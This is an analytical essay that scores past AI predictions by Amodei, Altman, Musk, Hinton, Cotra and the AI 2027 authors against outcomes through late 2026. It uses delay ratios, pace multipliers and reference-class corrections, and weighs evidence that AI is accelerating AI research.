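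According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a little under 50 percentage points, and Amodei was wrong by about 40. He was much more accurate about the direction than the date. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson put the company-wide share between 70% and 90% in January 2026. In May it was more than 80% of merged code, and TechSpot quotes Anthropic's finance chief as saying "90%-plus". If the forecast was only about Anthropic, it took roughly 14 months to come true, for a delay ratio of about 2.3 against the six-month limit.

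Other companies were much further behind. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of new American functions in the programming language Python on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public code submissions on GitHub, with data up to 1 December 2026, and found signs of an AI agent in 17.8%, which is a minimum because AI-written code need not be labeled. As a forecast about all code, Amodei's claim is almost certainly still unmet after nearly 21 months, and the ratio is at least 3.4.

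In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'". He thought these agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, might "materially change the output of companies", according to Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, although a forecast that the first agents "may" arrive is easy to meet. By September 2025 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year. But general-purpose agents struggled to find wide use that year, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of their own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

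The change Altman described was easier to see a few months later. By April 2026, coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). A lenient scorer could count Altman's forecast for 2025 as correct, but one who required a visible effect at many companies would date the change to early 2026, which gives a delay ratio of about 1.3.

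Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said in late 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, judged this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to score. Those abilities have since become more uneven. In August 2026 there was still no sign that AI could organise an ordinary wedding, yet in September it solved a famous problem in mathematics. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure", which means by the end of December 2026.

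### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to figures in AI Forecast Ledger, and the country still had a shortage in 2025. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about jobs.

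Hinton made a forecast about what software could do, but his advice relied on a second forecast, about how it would affect radiologists' jobs. The headcount shows that the advice was bad, because hospitals that followed it would have made the shortage worse, but it doesn't show how well software could read scans in 2021. The site graded him on whether AI had replaced radiologists, which is a reasonable reading of "stop training" but not of his five-year forecast. Even if software reads scans better than radiologists do, they may still have plenty to do, especially if demand for scans is growing.

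### Does "six months" mean six to 18?

In his October 2026 review, Todd concluded that company leaders were almost the only people who had been too optimistic about AI, and only slightly. He wrote that when they said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months, which is a delay ratio of 1 to 3. The table tests this rule on the claims above, assuming the same ratio holds for longer periods. It also includes a claim by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who in July 2025 thought it likely that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year.

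| Claim | Time allowed | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | 6 months | Over 80% after 14 months | About 2.3 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of all code | 6 months | Not met after almost 21 months | At least 3.4 |
| Altman: agents change companies' output | 12 months | Coding agents in wide use after about 15 months | About 1.3 |
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians | 12 months | A Millennium Prize problem solved after about 14 months | About 1.2 |
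| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | About 13 months | Not met after about two years | At least 1.8 |

The rule holds for Altman's and Schmidt's forecasts. It also holds for Amodei's if he meant only Anthropic, but it has already failed if he meant everyone. It will fail for Musk's claim too unless that claim comes true by early 2028. So far, all of these ratios are lower than those for Musk's two promises about driverless cars, which had reached 3.9 and 7.6 by the end of 2025.

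Of the four forecasts in the table, only Amodei's gave six months, so the test for that period relies on one forecast, which can be read in two ways. Todd also devised the rule after seeing what had happened over the previous 18 months, when progress was unusually fast. The range of 1 to 3 is also wide, since a leader would count as reliable even if everything took three times as long as predicted.

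Forecasts with later deadlines will make a better test. In January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which sets a deadline of January 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the official forecast that Anthropic sent to the White House in March 2025. In it, the company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. That same month, Amodei told a think tank audience that this would take two years, three, "maybe four", and that he was 70% or 80% confident. His spoken forecast therefore runs until 2029.

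In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had progressed about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of a year or two would be small for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the period he gave in his forecast about code.

### The sceptics' record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of AI companies, has made at least one prediction that clearly came true. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, for a bet. One task was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. jessicata thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task, and a reader thought it could probably do the coding task. Marcus's prediction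 was correct even if both tasks count as solved.

According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", but it came true about two months late. In 2023, jessicata also underestimated AI, predicting that it would still fail at certain simple word puzzles in 2025.

The writer at Redwood Research who checked Amodei's claim had also expected it to fail, which gives the sceptics a second correct forecast. But most sceptics' forecasts say that something will not happen within a year or less, and such forecasts usually come true, as Brooks's did. The same forecasts would look much less accurate if their deadlines were a year later. Aidan McLau, for example, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so anyone who doubted him was right, but a newer OpenAI system solved one nine months after the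 deadline.

Some sceptical forecasts are still open. One person on jessicata's list predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. That prediction already looks doubtful at Anthropic, where each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this figure overstates the gain, since more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In a company poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent guessed that AI had multiplied their output by four.

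jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, eight expected too much of AI and one expected too little. AI Forecast Ledger similarly lists one hit among five settled forecasts: Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These two records cover different people from the expert panels, which may explain why their results seem to contradict the panels'. The Ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, and jessicata notes that people who make striking short-range forecasts tend to expect striking progress. Panels also include people who expect little progress.

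### Forecasters who were too slow in 2026

Todd's forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress. In March 2025 he projected existing trends in AI to the end of 2026, and he now thinks about three of his figures were on track and three or four were too low. He made five formal forecasts after joining the LEAP panel that August. Three results were within his ranges or on course to be, and the other two, both benchmark scores, were far above them. He did better than most of the panel on METR's 80% measure of task length, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026 compared with the panel's forecast of about three.

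Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast trend continued. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress. On many benchmarks, a model that goes from 2% to 4% has improved about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%, because both have doubled their score. If a forecaster sees a gain of two points and expects two more, the forecast will be much too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

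In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten forecasts about what AI would do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing and one with about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | By August | Task with a 20% chance | By August |
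|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Organising | Child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Four-minute story that makes sense | Close | Ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
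| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

The dispute over the last task is about writing. AI had proved new theorems, but several people doubted that it could explain one well enough for a journal. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and felt that AI had met the forecast "in spirit".

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number reached so far isn't enough to show that. If she was well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August it had done two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones, which is close to what a good forecaster would expect with over four months to go. The timing is stronger evidence, since she had already decided by early March that her forecast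 for METR's time horizon was too low. She also warns that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Winning a game, for example, is easier to specify than organizing a wedding, which involves florists, relatives and changes of plan.

### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027, then speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario includes many numerical predictions along the way, so its authors can check whether events are keeping up with them.

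They measure this with a pace multiplier. For any point that both the scenario and the real world have reached, it is:

pace = time taken in the scenario ÷ time taken in reality

A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. For a single event, the pace is 1 divided by the delay ratio. In the scenario, an AI company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so the pace was 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

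If reality has not reached the forecast level, a scorer can estimate the pace of progress by finding when the scenario passed the actual level. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%. If the scenario's score rose steadily, it would have passed 74.5% about a fifth of the way through the period, so actual progress was about 0.2 times as fast as forecast.

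In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They later added that data up to July suggested about 75%. A further review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), gave 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

Dividing the scenario's remaining time by the multiplier gives a date. *AI 2027* had the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence running from about 21 to 33 months after publication. A multiplier of 65% moves this to 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, and one of 75% moves it to August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors thought the 65% range was slightly too early, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

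The single multiplier combines measures that differed widely. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation and the software benchmark were well behind. The average also depends on the method. The February figure averaged over categories of prediction, whereas averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Changing the method therefore made as much difference as five months of new data. The authors preferred the lower figure.

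Mistakes in the original scenario also affect the multiplier. The scenario included an incorrect graph of METR's time horizon. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' model implied. The forecasters have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping its own developers in early 2025. This lower starting point makes later progress look behind schedule even if it was as fast as they expected.

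The multiplier could also miss the scenario's main subject, the speed-up of AI progress. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Progress was therefore behind the scenario on average but ahead of it on its central measure, though the second result depends on a rough estimate for one company.

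Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who wrote one of the most aggressive AI scenarios, have changed their forecasts repeatedly. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November he and his co-authors all thought this likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Judged by that later view, their forecasts from earlier in 2026 were too cautious.

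### Technology and politics

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that its forecasts about technology held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. Writing before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents. He also expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing $100 million.

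He wrongly predicted that AI propaganda would surge and that AI would shift people's political views. He also expected the internet to split into separate ideological versions, such as one for a Christian coalition, but it did not. *AI 2027* made a similar but smaller mistake when it predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power together by the middle of 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

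Nardo's explanation is that forecasters of technology could extend a steady trend and take the result seriously even when it sounded like science fiction. Nobody can use that method to predict how the American public will react to an AI accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Kokotajlo's record doesn't fit this division perfectly, though. His revenue forecast was economic, and he also correctly expected chatbots to talk about their feelings and companies to control what they said. Two scenarios with the same lead author are also a small sample.

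Nardo adds that forecasts are becoming less precise. Kokotajlo wrote the first scenario alone, largely over a weekend, and it described one future five years away. A team spent months on *AI 2027*, which looked only two years ahead but came with wide ranges of dates. Nardo blames the growing influence of politics, which the team's models leave out. The team may also have been more honest about what it didn't know. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that people forecasting AI tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

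## Can the record be used to correct forecasts about AI?

Reference class forecasting corrects a prediction using the outcomes of similar past predictions. The forecaster picks a set of past cases, works out how often or how late the predicted events happened, and then adjusts for whatever makes the new case different. Suppose a city expects to open a tram line in four years. If earlier lines took 50% longer than planned, six years is a better starting guess. If land disputes caused most of those delays and this city already owns the land, five years may be a better guess than six.

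Using past cases to correct forecasts suits tram lines because cities have built many similar ones. People disagree about which past cases are similar to AI.

### Correcting a capability forecast

Suppose someone predicts in December 2026 that an AI system will reach some milestone within 12 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events up to July 2026 had moved at about 75% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. If the new forecast is too fast by the same amount, the milestone takes

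12 months ÷ 0.75 = 16 months

and arrives in April 2028 instead of December 2027. Four months is a small correction, but the delay ratio of 1.33 is just outside the 30% margin that Fye and colleagues allowed. They would have scored the original forecast as a failure.

The correction depends heavily on whose past forecasts go into the reference class:

| Reference class | Past record | A 12-month forecast becomes |
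|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 65% to 90% of the predicted pace | 13 to 18 months |
| Company leaders, by Todd's rule | Delay ratio of 1 to 3 | 12 to 36 months |
| Cotra's forecasts for 2026 | 30% to 50% faster than predicted | 8 to 9 months |

A reader should therefore add time to a chief executive's forecast and perhaps subtract time from a cautious researcher's. Some panel forecasts would need even more time subtracted, since AI had passed the score the experts predicted for the end of 2026 on hard programming problems before that year began.

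Progress also varied widely across the measures in *AI 2027*, so a single pace doesn't describe them all. Some were slightly ahead of schedule, while the software benchmark moved at about a fifth of the predicted pace, at which 12 months of predicted progress would take about five years.

### Correcting an adoption forecast

A hypothetical company sells an AI system for diagnosing patients from scans and test results. In December 2026 the company predicts that half of American hospitals will use the system within two years.

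The system could count as consumer software, because a doctor can open it on a phone. It is also hospital technology, which someone has to buy and teach staff to use. And it resembles a driverless car in that a rare mistake can kill someone, and the company has to prove that such mistakes are rare enough. The table applies delay ratios from each field to the two-year forecast.

| Reference class | Past cases and their delay ratios | Corrected date |
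|---|---|---|
| Consumer software | Internet users (about 1), online sales (0.33 and 2.4) | End of 2028, but anywhere from August 2027 to October 2031 |
| Hospital technology | Gene therapy (1.9) | October 2030 |
| Vehicles | Waymo's planned ride capacity (3 to 4, if growth continues) | End of 2032 to end of 2034 |

Changing the class moves the date by up to six years, three times the length of the original forecast. The hospital figure also rests on a single ten-year forecast about approvals, and nobody knows whether a two-year forecast about use would slip in the same proportion. A fuller list of hospital cases might give a later date, because doctors were expected to check patients' genes routinely before prescribing by 2020 and still weren't doing so in 2021.

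The best way to choose the right class is probably to ask who has to act before the first patient benefits. The company's forecast is about hospitals, so hospital technology is the best comparison, and 2030 is a more reasonable expectation than 2028. Consumer software would be a better comparison if the company had forecast how many doctors would try the system on their own phones.

### Does use spread slowly even when capability grows fast?

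The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect a long delay in the hospital case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform society too, but only as quickly as people and organisations can change.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their reasoning in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A developer has to build a model, someone has to turn it into a product, and people have to learn to use it. Organisations and laws may then have to change, which often requires many people to agree. A better model removes few of the obstacles at these later stages. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan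 and Kapoor therefore argue that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Asked by supporters of *AI 2027* what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025.

Measured adoption gives them mixed support. The table sets AI beside earlier technologies at roughly comparable stages.

| Technology | Reached the public | Use some years later |
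|---|---|---|
| Internet | About 1995 | About 100 million people in early 1998 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | About 800 million people a week in late 2025 |
| Online shopping | About 1995 | 0.6% of American retail sales at the end of 1999 |
| AI at work | November 2022 | 5.7% of American working hours at the end of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis | October 2020 | About 90,000 Waymo rides a day in September 2026 |

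After three years, ChatGPT had about eight times as many weekly users as the internet had users at the same stage. Its users already owned phones and computers, so they had far less to buy than early internet users did. The share of working hours is harder to compare with a share of sales, but it clearly doesn't indicate a slow start. If "use spreads slowly" refers to people trying AI or using it for part of their work, the evidence is against it.

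Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, however, is about impact, and that claim has held up better. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by 2026. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) wrote after a few weeks away for his wedding that he could easily have gone the whole time without thinking about AI. He called it a "rounding error" in everyday life and thought the change might take a century. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Vinsel (2026) likewise told colleagues in November that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. Both accounts are impressions, and AI has not been slow to arrive in either man's field.

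The gap between test scores and paid work also supports their view. Respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast the 2025 benchmark scores well, but Epoch AI warned against concluding much from this. The machine learning problems in RE-Bench, for instance, give quick feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas a real research project may have millions of lines of code. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced when they attempted open-ended research. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them.

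Revenue does not fit this argument well, because the same survey respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned. Customers evidently found many uses for systems that still could not do a whole job.

The two men's position has shifted on one point. In 2025 they said their argument would hold even if AI began improving its own design, because most obstacles lie outside the AI system. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He still did not expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly, but he acknowledged that software engineers and AI researchers were having to adapt before almost anyone else.

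By November, Kapoor and colleagues were setting up an organisation to study the obstacles and measure progress towards self-improvement. They pointed out that clinical trials need not stay slow, since regulators could change how companies test drugs. If they did, a delay ratio based on past medical technology could be too high.

### Can one trust the trend and add a small delay?

Others think forecasts of capability need less caution. They would extend a measured trend, or take a date from someone close to the work, and add a little time. Todd, for example, reads "six months" as six to 18. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly describes company leaders as among the most right about recent progress, although too optimistic. It predicts that events will come later than the leaders say, "but maybe only by a few years".

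Extending a measured trend has worked before. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, note that this correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human players in 1997. Most other early forecasts about AI did badly, perhaps because they were about machine intelligence in general, which nobody had a way to measure.

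Recent evidence supports trusting trends more than it supports adding a delay. For example, the trend in task length that METR tracks turned out to be faster than METR first estimated. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR suspected this early on, but that only six data points from 2024 onwards supported the faster rate. A cautious forecaster had good reason to stay with the older trend, but adding a delay to it would have made the forecast worse.

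Extending the most recent growth rate can fail too. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Eightfold growth from $30.4 billion would give about $243 billion by the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $115 billion on the most generous accounting, so it would have to more than double in three months to reach that figure.

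Correcting forecasts by adding a small delay is also hard when the forecast dates keep changing. In 2020 Metaculus forecasters put artificial general intelligence about 50 years away. By February 2026 their median forecast was 2033, two years later than it had been a year earlier. 80,000 Hours concluded that none of the five groups of forecasters it reviewed was especially reliable.

### What if AI is speeding up its own research?

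Adding a fixed delay to forecasts about AI makes sense only if progress is steady. Some researchers think that AI now does enough AI research to change the pace of progress. If they are right, the record of forecasts about trams, phones or even earlier AI systems is a poor guide to correcting current ones.

The best evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate covers well-defined tasks and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration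 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling of progress would require. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight,

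speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Without extra computing power, a two- to threefold speed-up therefore requires labour to rise by the square of that, or between four and nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that AI was now multiplying the value of Anthropic's research labour about tenfold. Staff informally estimated the multiple at around 12, up from a median guess of four in a company poll in March.

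If the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the assessment similarly but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

Even one doubling in the pace of progress would cancel the correction worked out for the capability forecast. If progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace for six months and then doubles to 150%, the first six months deliver 4.5 months' worth of predicted progress, and the remaining 7.5 months' worth takes five months. The milestone arrives after 11 months, one month earlier than originally forecast.

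#### The break in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that AI developers use the measure to set shared limits.

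Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who extended the old line in January 2026 would have been far too pessimistic about pretraining.

The implications for capability are less clear. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Similarly, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches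 models to solve problems. Loss does not reflect that stage, as Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December.

A measure that missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025 may exaggerate progress in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that two general capability indices do not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

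Other explanations do not involve AI doing research. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the delayed progress all at once, which would make the new slope a one-off catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

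The blogger nostalgebraist similarly argues, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit as OpenAI from training models to reason, but later. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and together they did not produce a fourfold speed-up. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's jump, because agents weren't yet good enough. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

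Sudden accelerations in earlier technologies varied in length. The surge in internet traffic was over within about two years, while the rapid fall in sequencing costs lasted more than four. The break in OpenAI's loss was only about ten months old in December 2026. The evidence is strong enough to make a pace multiplier based on 2025 data look out of date, but it is too early to tell whether AI research has had one jump or the first of several.

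Faster research also wouldn't make the hospital forecast much more likely to come true on time. The hospital's budgeting, insurance and legal review might take as long as usual even if the AI system improved twice as fast.

### Are the past cases too few to use?

A sceptic could reject all these corrections because they rest on a biased sample. People remember the internet, mobile phones, sequencing, driverless cars and online courses partly because the forecasts about them went so wrong. Choosing mobile phones and sequencing costs would suggest that forecasters are too cautious, while choosing the Picturephone and driverless cars would suggest that they are too optimistic.

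Even the most consistent pattern in those five cases is weak. Impact forecasts could be scored for four of the technologies, and for all four they were mostly too fast. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the forecasts for all four would still lean the same way one time in eight.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that any earlier technology resembles AI closely enough. AI has so many uses, from driving to medicine, that a single branch of it could have as broad an effect as most whole technologies. Experts they surveyed in 2020 ranked checking past forecasts among the field's highest priorities. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor go further, calling AI's social effects over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if AI capabilities stopped improving. They use history to explain why impact takes time, but they don't say how many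 years to add to a forecast.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the surveys of 2025 and 2026, because forecasters recorded their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. But the questions all concern one technology during two years of unusually fast progress, so dozens of forecasts may amount to only a few independent tests. A forecaster who moved every AI date earlier because of the panels' errors would be assuming that those two years were typical.

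The objection is right about precise corrections, but it doesn't justify making no correction at all. Anyone who leaves the hospital company's date unchanged is assuming a delay ratio of 1, and the record better supports a higher ratio.

### Which corrections survive a change of class?

Widening a forecast's range is still justified after every change is taken into account. About six in ten dated forecasts in published documents were off by more than 30% of the predicted time. At that rate, a milestone predicted in 12 months has less than an even chance of arriving between about eight and 16 months. The AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 missed in both directions, so the range should extend to earlier dates as well as later ones.

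Giving separate dates for capability and use is also useful wherever institutions have to act before a technology can be used, as with hospitals, driverless taxis and online degrees. It matters much less for consumer software, which millions of people can start using within weeks of its release. The length of the gap in one class can't be used to predict the gap in another, since even the two ratios for hospitals and vehicles differ by a factor of up to two.

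The record mostly supports adding time to dates given by people with something to sell. Executives' dates for cars and AI chiefs' dates for coding were both too early, though by very different amounts. There are exceptions, such as AT&T, which launched the Picturephone on schedule, although sales fell short of its forecasts.

The record does not support adding a fixed delay to forecasts of AI capability. Correcting the same 12-month forecast gives 16 months with one set of past forecasts and eight with another, and a change in the pace of research could make both corrections wrong. The case for correcting the hospital forecast is stronger. Corrections based on past forecasts about hospital technology and about vehicles both put the date after 2028, although they leave open whether it should be 2030 or 2034.
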